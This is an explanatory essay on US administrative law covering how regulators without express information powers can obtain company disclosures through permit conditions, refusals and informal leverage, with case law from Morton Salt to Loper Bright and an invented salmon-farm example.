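# Obtaining disclosure through approval conditions when a regulator has no express information power

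## What information powers are and how an approval can substitute for them

A regulator is a government agency that oversees some private activity, such as selling medicines or running a bank. It needs information held mostly by the companies it oversees. Legislatures give many agencies an *information power*, which is legal authority to make someone hand over information, enforceable by a penalty or court order. They also forbid some activities without an agency's permission, and a company that wants permission will usually answer the agency's questions. Some agencies can grant or refuse permission but have no express power to demand information, or none that covers the information they want. The question is when such an agency may lawfully use the permission to get that information.

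### The information powers

United States federal agencies rely mainly on four information powers. One is the *subpoena*, a written order to testify or to produce documents. The agency usually cannot punish a refusal itself, so it asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who then disobeys the court is in contempt and risks fines or jail. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson 2004), a study of how regulators get information from industry, points out that a determined company can prolong this process through several rounds of administrative and judicial review. The company rarely wins in the end. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted "official curiosity" as a sufficient reason for a demand. Since then, an agency with statutory authority to demand information has needed little more than a request that is relevant to a legitimate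 purpose and not patently unreasonable.

A *report order* requires a company to answer an agency's questions in writing, so the order can produce a document that did not exist before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has had this power since 1914. At the time of the 2004 study, courts could fine a company up to $25,000 a day under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal chemicals statute, for failing to report what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required.

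An *inspection* power lets officials enter a site and examine it. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.*, a company may insist on a warrant unless its industry has a long history of close supervision. The agency can get the warrant without suspecting a violation if it chooses sites under a neutral plan, so refusing entry mostly just delays the inspection.

A *record-keeping rule* applies earlier, requiring companies to create and keep records that an official can later ask for. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, has relied on its authority to write such rules when collecting confidential workforce data by race and gender.

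Nearly all large US federal business regulators have *monitoring authority*, the power to collect non-public information regularly and without suspicion of wrongdoing. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) examined all nineteen federal agencies with more than 1,000 employees and a mission of regulating business, drawing on statutes, staff manuals, budget requests, job postings and interviews with at least one current or former employee of each agency or its parent department. Sixteen could both inspect premises and collect records. The FTC and the EEOC could collect records but not make routine visits. Only the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections and labour disputes, had no substantial monitoring authority; it examines employers mostly after someone has accused them.

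Regulators without information powers are probably rare among big agencies that police business, but the sample leaves out small and medium-sized regulators and the Patent and Trademark Office, whose main job is to grant patents and register trademarks. An agency that can demand some information may still lack the power to demand other information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of the sixteen, yet Coglianese and colleagues note that it had no general subpoena power when it set out to regulate tobacco in the 1990s. Its investigators learned a good deal from patent applications, in which tobacco companies had advertised their methods of controlling nicotine. The companies disclosed these methods to the patent office because they wanted patents, and would not have told the FDA.

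Partial gaps like these seem to be the usual kind. Van Loo (2019) observes in *The Missing Regulatory State* that federal regulators do not regularly monitor the companies behind large online platforms, and argues that the FTC has the power to do so but has not used it. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) propose in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* that Congress give every agency broad, express information powers that extend to the training data and weights (the learned numerical settings) of machine-learning systems. They would also let agencies order a company to run tests and report the results, because companies sometimes answer that the study an agency wants does not exist.

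### Why companies keep quiet

Companies share information that helps them, but getting them to share the rest is harder. Coglianese and colleagues explain why with a game between two firms in the same industry. Suppose each firm gets a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. If only one discloses, it gets 8 and the other gets 0, and if both disclose, they get 6 each. Neither gains by disclosing first, so both stay silent. Now suppose firm B would get 11 by disclosing alone, perhaps because the resulting regulation would hurt its rival more, and firm A would get only 4 if both disclosed. B is then better off disclosing whatever A does. A expects this and also discloses, because it would get 4 instead of 0.

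In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays resisted a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson broke with the other makers and announced that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, so it had little to lose.

When an industry stays silent, a regulator has to find a firm that will disclose information or give one a reason to. Other firms can punish whoever talks; a former retail executive described competitors later trying to delay some of the company's new construction. Making approval conditional on disclosure is one way to change these incentives, because it rewards each applicant individually for disclosing. This is the first of six tactics the study describes. The others are mandatory reporting and access, rewards, voluntary requests,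 formal contact with industry, and informal contact.

The tactic is fairly common. In 2003 the White House budget office estimated that people had to answer 39.7 percent of authorised federal information requests to get or keep a benefit, and 38.4 percent to avoid civil or criminal sanctions. "Benefit" presumably includes grants and payments as well as approvals, so the first figure overstates the role of approvals by an unknown amount.

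### Approvals

"Approval" here means any official permission that someone needs before acting. Congress used "license" in much the same way in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The APA's definition covers permits, certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". Congress also listed "conditioning" among the things an agency may do in licensing, but a definition does not by itself give any particular agency the power to attach conditions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, put the federal total in 2015 at tens of thousands of permits a year, and the total including state and local permits is in the millions, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*.

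*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014) gives the fullest general account of the permit power. It responds to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who two decades earlier had called permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. Epstein objected that the legislature first forbids an activity and then leaves an agency to permit it on whatever terms the agency likes. Biber and Ruhl concede that the power is vast, open to abuse and neglected by scholars, but they think the rest of his critique caricatures permitting, partly because many permits work nothing like that.

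Biber and Ruhl's (2016) condensed version of the article, also titled *The Permit Power Revisited*, sets out six elements of a permit. A statute must delegate the power, expressly or by implication; an administrative agency must exercise it; the agency must have discretion; courts must be able to review the decision; the agency must give affirmative permission; and the permission must be for an act that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The agency's leverage comes from the prohibition, so an agency that can offer only a seal of approval for something companies may do anyway has much less to bargain with.

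Biber and Ruhl also distinguish *specific* permits from *general* ones. For a specific permit, a company submits a detailed application and waits for the agency to review it. With a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category may go ahead, sometimes without giving notice. An agency learns from specific permits who is doing what, where and with what effects, and it can combine the files to build a picture of an industry. If a general permit doesn't require notice, the agency doesn't learn from it who is using it. This complicates the reply to Epstein, because the general permits that would curb an agency's bargaining power also provide the least information.

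### Three uses of an approval, and what each one compels

In an invented example, Calder Fish wants to raise salmon in pens off the coast. A statute forbids ocean pens without a permit from the Coastal Office, which may grant or refuse permits to protect wild fish. The statute gives the office no power to issue subpoenas, order reports or conduct inspections, and it sets no record-keeping rules. The office wants to see Calder's records of disease outbreaks at the company's farms abroad.

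The office might refuse the permit until Calder hands over the records. If Calder gives up on the pens instead, it can keep the records without being fined or held in contempt. If it builds the pens anyway, it faces a penalty for farming without a permit, not for withholding the records.

Or the office might grant the permit on a condition that lasts as long as the permit does, such as reporting every outbreak within a week. This lets the office obtain information that does not exist yet, which it cannot do by refusing an application. If Calder stops reporting, the office can suspend or revoke the permit. By then the pens are full of fish, so losing the permit would hurt Calder far more than never getting it. Under some statutes, any breach of a permit's terms is also punishable by a fine. The condition then works much like a report order, because a breach can lead to a penalty as well as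 the loss of the permit.

The office could also just ask. An official rings while the application is pending and mentions that the disease records would be helpful. Calder has received no order and could decline, but it expects to need more permits, so it sends the records. Coglianese and colleagues list closer scrutiny and deliberate delay over later applications among the informal penalties that such repeat applicants face. The official's call is an example of *informal leverage*, a request that a company meets because the agency could refuse, delay or restrict something the company wants.

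Whether an approval condition "compels" Calder to disclose depends on what the word means. Under a subpoena, silence becomes unlawful once a court has ordered an answer. Under an approval condition, the company can lawfully stay silent but must forgo the activity. The approval is therefore legally weaker, but it can easily be the stronger instrument financially. A company whose whole business depends on a permit might prefer a daily fine to a refusal, while a company with other plans can go without the permit. The pressure depends on how much the approval is worth to the applicant, which has little to do with how badly the agency needs the facts.

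The Coastal Office's leverage also extends only to those who need its permit. A rival that raises salmon in tanks on land doesn't need one and can ignore the office's requests for information. So can the laboratory that tested Calder's fish, even if it has better records than Calder does. And once the office has granted Calder a permit without conditions, it has little to bargain with until Calder wants a renewal or a change.

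Applicants have reason to send selective or false information, and an agency often cannot check it. Coglianese and colleagues cite Eli Lilly, which left overseas deaths out of its application to market the drug Oraflex; the drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it. Formal information powers have the same weakness, because they also rely on the regulated party to answer. When the EPA offered to waive penalties for companies that had failed to hand over studies of toxic substances, it received 11,000 old studies.

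The best-known case of an approval substituting for an information power is thalidomide, a sleeping drug that caused severe birth defects. As Van Loo tells it, the manufacturer's application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA examiner, in the early 1960s. Under the statute then in force, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA responded within sixty days. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence before each deadline, while the company contacted the agency more than forty-six times to speed up the review. The FDA could not compel the company to produce the data, which the company did not have. They were still arguing when reports of birth defects arrived from Germany. Kelsey's requests never produced the missing evidence, but they kept the drug off the American market, which an unanswered subpoena would not have done.

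In 1962 Congress wrote tougher evidence requirements into the statute, which may have been necessary. James Zelenay, a commentator whom Van Loo cites, thought the FDA had probably lacked authority until then to delay an application merely because its information was insufficient.

The first question about a demand for information is whether the agency has authority to make it, because the APA bars investigative demands that no law authorises. If the agency has that authority, the next questions are whether it may lawfully refuse approval because information is missing, and whether it may make continued disclosure a condition of approval. The Constitution and trade secret protection (which covers valuable information that a company keeps confidential) may limit a demand that the statute allows. Informal requests need separate treatment, because there may be no order for a court to review and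 it is not obvious who can sue. Drugs and new chemicals offer the longest record of what agencies have obtained through approvals. Canada, Britain, the European Union and China have their own answers to the legal questions. All of this bears on the 2026 episode over export licences and government access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and on proposals to license the development of advanced AI.

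## Checking whether the agency may demand the information at all

Under section 555(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the APA, an agency may not issue, make or enforce any "requirement of a report, inspection, or other investigative act or demand" unless a law authorises it. This provision does not itself authorise any demand, so anyone making, resisting or judging one has to look for the authority elsewhere.

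The agency's authority is easiest to check in a fixed order. The first step is to look in the agency's own statutes for an express information power that covers this information and this company. If there is none, the next step is to look for a general power to make rules and ask whether a reporting rule would carry out a task that Congress gave the agency. If that power doesn't cover the demand, the question is whether the agency could do its job without the information. A court that thinks it couldn't may find an *implied power*, one that the statute does not state but that a stated power needs in order to work. The last step is to look for any provision that forbids the demand, since it can stop an agency that otherwise has the authority it needs.

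### Express powers

In August 1975 the FTC ordered 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their 1974 financial results by line of business. It wanted to see which markets were unusually profitable or unprofitable, and to choose targets for investigation. In a second survey, it asked more than 1,100 corporations for the value of the goods they had shipped in 1972. Some companies refused, and the FTC took them to court. Lawyers know the case as the FTC line-of-business litigation or as *Deering Milliken*, after one of the companies.

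The companies accepted that section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order reports, but argued that it should have used the APA's rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. The D.C. Circuit (1978), a federal appeals court, disagreed. It held that report orders are investigative acts, which need legal authority under section 555(c) but no rulemaking. It also upheld the lower court's findings that the questions were relevant and not unduly burdensome, and gave the companies thirty days to answer. An agency with an express power can therefore question a large part of an industry by sending orders.

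The lenient review of agency demands for information comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which accepted official curiosity as reason enough for a demand. The Supreme Court required that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. Agencies rarely have trouble meeting the last two requirements. But the first requires that Congress has given the agency a power to ask, and the Court spent several pages establishing that Congress had done so.

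The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices, and an appeals court had enforced the order. About four years after the companies filed their compliance reports, the FTC demanded new and far more detailed ones. Morton Salt and International Salt refused. The Supreme Court found that section 5 of the FTC Act, under which the agency prohibits unfair competition, "confers no power to investigate this or any other matter". It found the power in section 6, which covers special reports. So an agency's power to decide something and its power to ask about it can be in different sections of a statute, and Congress may have written only one of them. But a licensing agency could quote the same passage in its favor, because the Court added that without a power to investigate "all others would be vain".

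The companies also objected that the FTC had never used section 6 in this way. The Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, and does not gain one by using it without challenge. By that reasoning, an agency that has kept an unauthorised question on its application form for thirty years still has no authority to ask it. The Court declined to consider whether the order was too burdensome, because neither company had asked the FTC to narrow it. A company that objects to the breadth of a demand should raise the objection with the agency before going to court.

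### The "public interest" and Form 395-B

Many licensing statutes tell the agency to act in the "public interest", but that phrase does not necessarily allow it to ask about anything the public might care about. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, came close to reading it that broadly in February 2024, when it ordered most broadcasters to file Form 395-B every year. The form counts employees by race, ethnicity and gender in each of ten job categories, and the FCC planned to post the answers on its website under each broadcaster's name. The FCC first collected such data in 1970 but had not done so in the 22 years before the order.

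Broadcasters challenged the order in *National Religious Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025). The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the order because the FCC lacked statutory authority. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's opinion goes through the provisions the FCC had cited.

The court held that the phrase "public interest" guides how the FCC uses its existing powers and does not add new ones. The FCC must connect each action to "a distinct grant of authority". The court relied partly on its own 2024 decision against a rule requiring companies to disclose the diversity of their boards. Under that decision, a public interest clause lets an agency protect people only from the harms its statute targets. A securities exchange, for instance, could not write a rule to protect investors from tobacco. The FCC had not explained how data on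 workforce trends served any aim of the Communications Act, the statute that created the agency.

The FCC could not rely on its general powers either, for a similar reason. Two provisions let it do what is "necessary" to carry out its functions, but it could not name a function that required collecting this data. Section 403 lets it open inquiries, but only into matters that the Act already covers. The FCC cited older cases upholding section 403 inquiries, but the court replied that the FCC had conducted those inquiries to support its licensing work.

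The remaining argument, and the most important one here, is that the FCC needed the data to decide who should hold a licence. The FCC had made this very hard to argue by stating in its order that the data's purpose was to understand the industry's workforce and report to Congress. It also promised not to use the data to judge any station's compliance with the employment rules, and to quickly dismiss any challenge to a licence renewal that was based on the form.

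In 1998 and 2001 the D.C. Circuit struck down related FCC rules because they pressed stations to consider race, and in the later case also sex, when recruiting. In 2001 the court cited the threat of investigation by an agency with "life and death power" over broadcasters. The FCC seems to have made its promises to avoid a third defeat on constitutional grounds, but they gave up the link to licensing that might have supplied its authority.

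The Fifth Circuit added that the licensing sections "do not direct the FCC to condition the issuance of licenses" on workforce data. The more plausible reading of this remark is that the information must bear on something the licensing statute makes relevant. A stricter reading, under which Congress must name every item on an application form, can't be right as a general rule, because section 308 of the same Act lets the FCC prescribe by regulation the facts that applicants must supply about their qualifications. The court offered the remark only as a fallback, in case the FCC was claiming a licensing purpose.

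The FCC's last argument was that Congress had ratified the form. A 1992 law barred the FCC from revising its equal employment rules or the related forms, and Congress had looked at data from the form when it passed that law. The court answered that a ban on changing a form limits the agency without giving it any power. Even if Congress had ratified the form, it had tied it to the 1992 rules on recruiting women and minorities, which the D.C. Circuit had since struck down.

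The court did not rule on the broadcasters' constitutional arguments. *Court Finds FCC Has No Authority to Require EEO Form 395-B*, a commentary published by the Nevada Broadcasters Association, points out that other appeals courts are free to read the FCC's authority more broadly.

### Information that a stated task requires

The same court had ruled much more favorably half a century earlier for the Federal Power Commission, the predecessor of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Commission set the price of natural gas sold across state lines for resale, and it had relied on summaries from the producers' trade association for information about the industry. In the 1970s it tried to replace these summaries with three forms of its own, and producers challenged all of them.

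Form 64 required large producers to report each year what they and their affiliates spent on exploring for gas and developing it. Section 16 of the Natural Gas Act expressly lets the commission prescribe reports and their contents, so the producers in the Fifth Circuit's *Superior Oil Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1977) had little choice but to concede that it could make them report on their own gas business. But they objected to reporting on affiliates that were not themselves gas companies under the Act.

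The court upheld the requirement because the commission had to know production costs to set a fair price. A producer could move cheap and expensive gas properties between affiliates so that its interstate sales came from the expensive ones. Its reported costs would then look high, and the commission would set the price too high. Without the affiliates' figures, the commission could not detect this or fulfill the Act's main purpose of protecting consumers.

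The court changed only the plan for publication. The commission could publish combined figures, but before releasing individual questionnaires it had to weigh the harm to producers and give them time to go to court.

Courts split on the other two forms. The Fifth Circuit had already upheld Form 45 in 1975, even though it covered sales within a single state, which the commission could not regulate. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, set aside Form 40, on gas reserves. It required substantial evidence that the commission's need outweighed the burden on producers, and found that the commission had dismissed their objections without proper consideration. Form 40 therefore failed because it was poorly justified, while Form 395-B failed for lack of authority. An agency can fix a poor justification by redoing the work, but fixing a lack of authority takes an act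 of Congress, or at least a different and honest account of what the information is for.

The two Fifth Circuit decisions are easy to reconcile because the gas data was needed for a decision that Congress had told the commission to make, while the workforce data wasn't needed for any decision. But neither case involved an agency with only a permit power. The gas commission had an express power to require reports and needed an implied one only to reach the affiliates, and the FCC had several information powers, though none covered what it was asking for.

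The Coastal Office is a purer case because it can refuse a salmon pen to protect wild fish but has no express information power. It can argue that it cannot judge the danger to wild fish without knowing whether an applicant's farms have spread disease before. This is close to the reasoning about gas affiliates. Its argument for asking Calder Fish about wages or executive pay would be much weaker. It could hardly claim an implied power to question the rival that raises salmon in tanks on land, because it has no permit decision to make about that rival.

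### Implied powers after Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision gave a considerable advantage to agencies making arguments like the Coastal Office's. A court had to accept an agency's permissible interpretation of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if the court would have read the statute differently.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about monitoring. Fishing companies objected to paying for observers required under a fishery management plan, according to the environmental law reporter ELR (2024). The Court held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, and that ambiguity does not by itself show that Congress left the question to the agency. It added that deference is perhaps "least appropriate" when the question is the scope of the agency's own power. It did not decide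 whether the companies had to pay.

An agency that claims an implied power therefore has to persuade a judge that the best reading of its statute includes that power. Showing that the statute leaves room for it isn't enough. The agency's own view may still help, especially if it has held that view consistently since soon after Congress passed the statute, or if the view rests on facts within its expertise. For example, a judge would probably give weight to what the Coastal Office's biologists could explain about how well past outbreaks predict future ones.

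Congress can still give an agency discretion. If a statute lets an agency require "such information as it finds necessary", the court decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. A general rulemaking power probably gives an agency some of the same discretion, though *National Religious Broadcasters* shows that the rule must still carry out a task Congress assigned.

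*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, but the change may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The Supreme Court left in place its earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including those that relied on *Chevron*. *Superior Oil* predates *Chevron* and so did not rely on it, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FCC in 2025 without citing *Loper Bright*. The change most hurts agencies whose case for an implied power is plausible but not compelling, because such a case might have been enough under *Chevron*.

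### Provisions that forbid a demand

Even when an agency has clear authority to demand information, another statute may prohibit the demand, depending on exactly what that statute covers. In the FTC's line-of-business litigation, companies cited a law that bars other agencies from requiring companies to hand over their own copies of their census reports. The FTC admitted that its question about shipments was much the same as the Census Bureau's. The D.C. Circuit held that the law protected the copies but not the facts in them, so the FTC could ask companies for those facts directly.

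The prohibition that matters most often is in the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA). A federal agency must get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it puts the same questions to ten or more "persons", a term that includes companies. Congress passed the PRA in 1980 to replace a 1942 statute, and the Justice Department's *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980* (1982) explains that the ten-person threshold comes from the older law.

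OMB's regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), set out the procedure. For a form that is not part of a proposed rule, the agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to OMB, which must allow at least 30 more days for comments and has 60 days to decide. These periods alone take three to four months, although OMB can shorten them in an emergency. The agency must show that it will actually use the information, cannot get it elsewhere in government, and has chosen the least burdensome way to ask. If the form asks for trade secrets, the agency must also have procedures to protect them. OMB clears a form for at most three years and gives it a control number, which the agency must display. Independent commissions such as the FCC can override a refusal.

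Clearance does not give an agency authority it otherwise lacks, but it helps an applicant check whether that authority exists. The agency must tell people whether answering is voluntary, mandatory or required for a benefit, and in the last two cases it must cite the law behind the requirement. That citation is a good place to start looking for an information power.

The Act originally covered less than it does now. In the 1980s the Labor Department required employers to label hazardous chemicals, give workers safety data sheets and train them. OMB disapproved three parts of the rule. In *Dole v. United Steelworkers of America* (1990), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that OMB had no power to do so, because the Act covered only information that an agency collects for its own use, not information that a rule makes companies give their workers.

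In 1995 Congress rewrote the definition in the U.S. Code to include requirements to disclose facts "to third parties or the public". If the Coastal Office makes all permit-holders post disease outbreaks on their own websites, it needs clearance just as it would if they reported the outbreaks to the office.

### An industry of five firms

An agency usually can't rely on the ten-person threshold just because it regulates a small industry. Suppose that the Coastal Office is a federal agency and that only five companies, Calder among them, raise salmon in ocean pens. OMB's regulations would still deem any reporting duty in a rule of general application to involve ten or more persons, and they would presume the same of questions addressed to all or most of the industry.

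| What the Coastal Office does | Does it need clearance? |
|---|---|
| Makes a rule that every permit-holder must report outbreaks | Yes, however few permit-holders there are |
| Sends the same questionnaire to all five companies | Yes, unless it can rebut the presumption |
| Sends the same questionnaire to two companies, which answer for themselves | No |
| Asks Calder alone about its farms abroad | No |
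| Opens a case file on Calder and asks about a suspected breach | No |

The verbs "deem" and "presume" suggest that the office could rebut the presumption about the questionnaire by proving that it will reach fewer than ten persons. The count covers twelve months and includes separately incorporated subsidiaries to which a company can be expected to pass the questions on. If each of the five companies passes the questionnaire to one subsidiary that runs its pens, the total is ten. Calling the questionnaire voluntary or asking the questions by telephone makes no difference.

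An agency might also challenge the regulation. Congress wrote "ten or more persons" in the statute, and OMB decided to treat some smaller groups as ten. After *Loper Bright*, a court would ask whether Congress gave OMB the discretion to do that, rather than simply accept OMB's view. Congress did authorise OMB to make rules under the Act, so the regulation may well survive, but a company with four competitors can't be certain that it will.

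Because a request to a single person is exempt, an official reviewing Calder's application can ask about Calder's own circumstances without clearance, and can ask unscripted follow-up questions about its answers to a cleared form. The exemption for investigations applies only after the agency opens a file on a particular party, so it does not cover a general inquiry into a class of licence-holders.

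### Leaving an uncleared form blank

Nobody can be penalised for ignoring a form that needed clearance if it lacks a valid control number, or if the agency fails to tell people that they need not answer a form without one. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "penalty" to include denying, suspending or revoking a licence. An agency may not refuse an approval merely because the applicant left such a form unanswered. It must let the applicant prove in any other reasonable way that they meet the condition the form was meant to check, so Calder might send a vet's certificate in place of the office's disease questionnaire. If OMB has disapproved the whole form, the agency must approve an otherwise qualified applicant without asking for further proof on that condition.

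A dispute over a mobile telephone licence shows how much this check can matter. In 1986 the FCC held a lottery for the right to serve Portland, Maine. The winner, which became a partnership called PortCell, had to show a firm commitment from a lender, but its letter of credit was inadequate. The FCC eventually dismissed the application and gave the licence to a competitor, Northeast, which built a network and began service in 1994. PortCell had meanwhile objected that the FCC had no clearance for the financial requirement when PortCell applied, but the FCC refused to consider the objection because PortCell had raised it too late.

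In 1995 Congress amended the PRA so that people could raise the defence at any time during the proceedings. The FCC changed its mind, let PortCell submit a new letter of credit, and took the licence away from Northeast. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Saco River Cellular, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), nearly twelve years after the lottery. PortCell still had to show that it had the money, because the Act excused it only from the uncleared filing requirement, not from the financial standard.

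Northeast had argued that Congress itself had imposed the requirement, which would have put it outside the Act's protection. OMB's regulations do allow a penalty when a statute itself imposes the duty to provide information, as with filing a tax return. The court replied that section 308 of the Communications Act only authorised the FCC to ask about applicants' finances. The FCC had chosen to ask, so it needed clearance. An agency that relies on a general or implied power cannot use Northeast's argument, because it can never say that Congress itself required the answer.

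An applicant must raise the defence while the case is open. In *Mobilfone v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit refused to read *Saco River* as removing every procedural obstacle, and held that it excuses lateness only while proceedings on the particular licence or application continue.

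## Refusing an approval because information is missing

An agency that has authority to ask an applicant a question, but no subpoena to compel an answer, can refuse the approval if the applicant doesn't respond. Refusal is the strongest use of an approval because many licensing statutes require the applicant to show that it qualifies, rather than requiring the agency to prove that something is wrong. Under those statutes, an agency that can't tell whether the applicant qualifies has to turn it down.

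### Who has to prove what

When a statute requires a formal hearing, the APA places the burden of proof on whoever is asking for an order, including an applicant for a licence. For less formal decisions, the burden depends on the licensing statute and the agency's rules.

Whether a regulator can refuse an approval because information is missing can depend on the exact wording of the statute. Suppose the Coastal Office may permit a salmon pen only if it finds that the pen will not harm wild fish. If Calder Fish withholds the disease records from its farms abroad, the office can refuse because it cannot make that finding. It does not have to show that those farms were ever diseased. But if the statute requires the office to grant every permit unless it finds that the pen will harm wild fish, withholding the records helps Calder, because the office has no ground for refusing without evidence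 of harm.

Drug law puts the burden on the applicant. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without the FDA's approval. The applicant must submit full reports of its studies, a list of ingredients and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA must refuse approval on any of seven grounds. One is that it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", and another is that the company's studies did not include adequate safety tests "by all methods reasonably applicable". The FDA can therefore reject a drug without finding it dangerous, because the study needed to settle the question doesn't exist. The tougher requirements of 1962 added another ground, a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works, as a federal appeals court recounted in *Pfizer Inc. v. Richardson* (1970).

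A company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a court, but the court must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The drug normally stays off the market in the meantime.

The same section also limits what information the FDA can require before approving a drug. If no ground for refusal applies, the FDA "shall" approve the drug. For generic copies, Congress listed what an application must contain and barred the FDA from requiring anything more.

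### New York's 251 streams

Constitution Pipeline Company wanted to build a 121-mile gas pipeline, mostly in New York, that would cross or disturb 251 of the state's streams. Under the Clean Water Act, the company needed New York to certify that the project would meet the state's water quality standards. If the state refused, no federal agency could issue a permit for the project.

New York's environment department preferred the company to drill under streams, which leaves their beds and banks undisturbed, rather than dig trenches through them. Wherever the company planned to dig, the department wanted it to explain why drilling would not work at that stream. The company's study first narrowed the 251 streams to 89. It then excluded most of those less than 30 feet wide, which left 26, and excluded half of those largely because of cost. The company planned to drill under the remaining 13 streams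 and dig through the other 238.

The department first raised the matter in 2012 and repeated its request in letters, meetings and visits to the streams. On December 31, 2014, it gave the company a table to fill in, and three weeks later the company said it could not complete the table. When the department refused the certificate in April 2016, it had full data on soil and rock for only two crossings.

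In *Constitution Pipeline Co. v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2017), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the department's refusal. The company did not deny that the department had asked for information, but argued that it had supplied enough because the industry did not treat drilling under narrow streams as standard practice. The court answered that "industry preferences do not circumscribe environmental relevance" and deferred to the department on which information mattered. It compared the company to visa applicants in an earlier case, who were free to leave questions unanswered "at their own peril". It added that an agency can act unlawfully by granting a permit on too little information.

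*Loper Bright* probably does little to weaken this decision. The Second Circuit interpreted the federal statutes for itself and deferred only on whether the missing data was significant, a factual question of the kind on which agencies still get deference. The department had also made deference easy by asking its questions early and repeatedly and tying them to published standards.

The company had also objected to questions about blasting, the depth of the pipe and other routes. The court held that the state could consider a less damaging route, and it left some of the other objections undecided because one sound reason was enough to uphold the refusal. An agency with a long list of questions may therefore need to defend only the ones that justify its decision. Like Kelsey's requests about thalidomide, the refusal stopped the project from going ahead without the data but did not get New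 York the data.

### Applicants who threaten to walk away

A refusal also hurts the public if people want what the applicant is offering. In the 1950s, four oil companies agreed to sell an enormous quantity of natural gas from under the Gulf of Mexico to Tennessee Gas, a pipeline company, for 22.4 cents per thousand cubic feet. They needed a certificate from the Federal Power Commission. Under the Natural Gas Act, the commission could issue one only if it found that "public convenience and necessity" required the sale, and otherwise had to deny the application. Lawyers call the case *CATCO*, after the four companies' collective name.

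In April 1957 the commission refused a permanent certificate because the companies had not justified the price, the highest that anyone had proposed for a sale to Tennessee Gas. The companies replied that they could not produce enough evidence "within any reasonable period". In May the commission again found too little evidence in the record for an unconditional certificate, and offered a conditional one with a starting price of 18 cents. After one day the price could rise to 22.4 cents, but the companies would have to refund the increase if they failed to justify it.

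The companies turned this down, and Tennessee Gas warned that they would cancel the contracts and its customers would lose the gas. The commission heard more argument but no new evidence, then gave the companies an unconditional certificate at the full price. It explained that the exact starting price mattered less to the public than the assurance of so much gas.

The U.S. Supreme Court (1959) ordered the commission to reconsider. It found nothing illegal in the companies' conduct, since they had not yet committed their gas to the interstate market and could turn down terms they disliked. But it found that the commission was wrong to reverse its position without supporting evidence. Nothing in the record showed that customers urgently needed the gas. No testimony showed that the companies would sell it elsewhere, and they could hardly have sold that much profitably outside the interstate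 market, which carried about 90 percent of commercial gas. The commission did not defend its order and suggested that, if the Court was going to rule against it, the lack of evidence was the best ground.

Applicants may therefore use the public's need for their product as leverage against the agency. This leverage is greatest before they commit themselves. Once a company had dedicated gas to interstate customers, it could not withdraw it without the commission's approval, just as Calder can't easily leave once its pens are full of fish. The agency may also take a threat into account if it has evidence that the threat is real. The Act required the commission to weigh everything relevant to the public interest, and a proven shortage might have justified accepting a weaker case on price.

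Citing *CATCO*, an official can warn an applicant who threatens to leave that a court would overturn an approval granted on an empty record. The warning is credible only if somebody would sue. In *CATCO*, gas utilities in New York and New Jersey sued, along with New York's utility regulator, because more than a million consumers faced higher bills. When the harm from missing information would be spread thinly or appear years later, perhaps nobody will have enough reason to challenge an approval.

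### Questions about uses nobody applied for

The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its proposed label, but doctors may prescribe it for other uses and other patients. Companies tested many drugs only on adults, so doctors treating children had to guess at a dose or fall back on an older medicine. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months of market exclusivity for drugs they tested in children at the FDA's request. The FDA thought incentives alone would leave gaps, so in 1998 it issued the Pediatric Rule, which let it require these studies even if the label disclaimed any use in children.

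A doctors' association and two advocacy groups sued. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA* (2002), Judge Henry Kennedy held that the FDA had no authority to issue the rule. The drug statute concerns safety under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the labelling. The FDA argued that if doctors commonly gave a drug to children, its label "suggested" that use. Kennedy replied that a label does not suggest a use it expressly disclaims. On the FDA's reading, the agency could regulate any unlabelled use that a manufacturer knew to be common. The rule also let the FDA withhold approval from a drug that had passed the statutory tests, which was hard to reconcile with the requirement that it "shall" approve such drugs. The rule also conflicted with the voluntary scheme, which Congress had renewed earlier in 2002.

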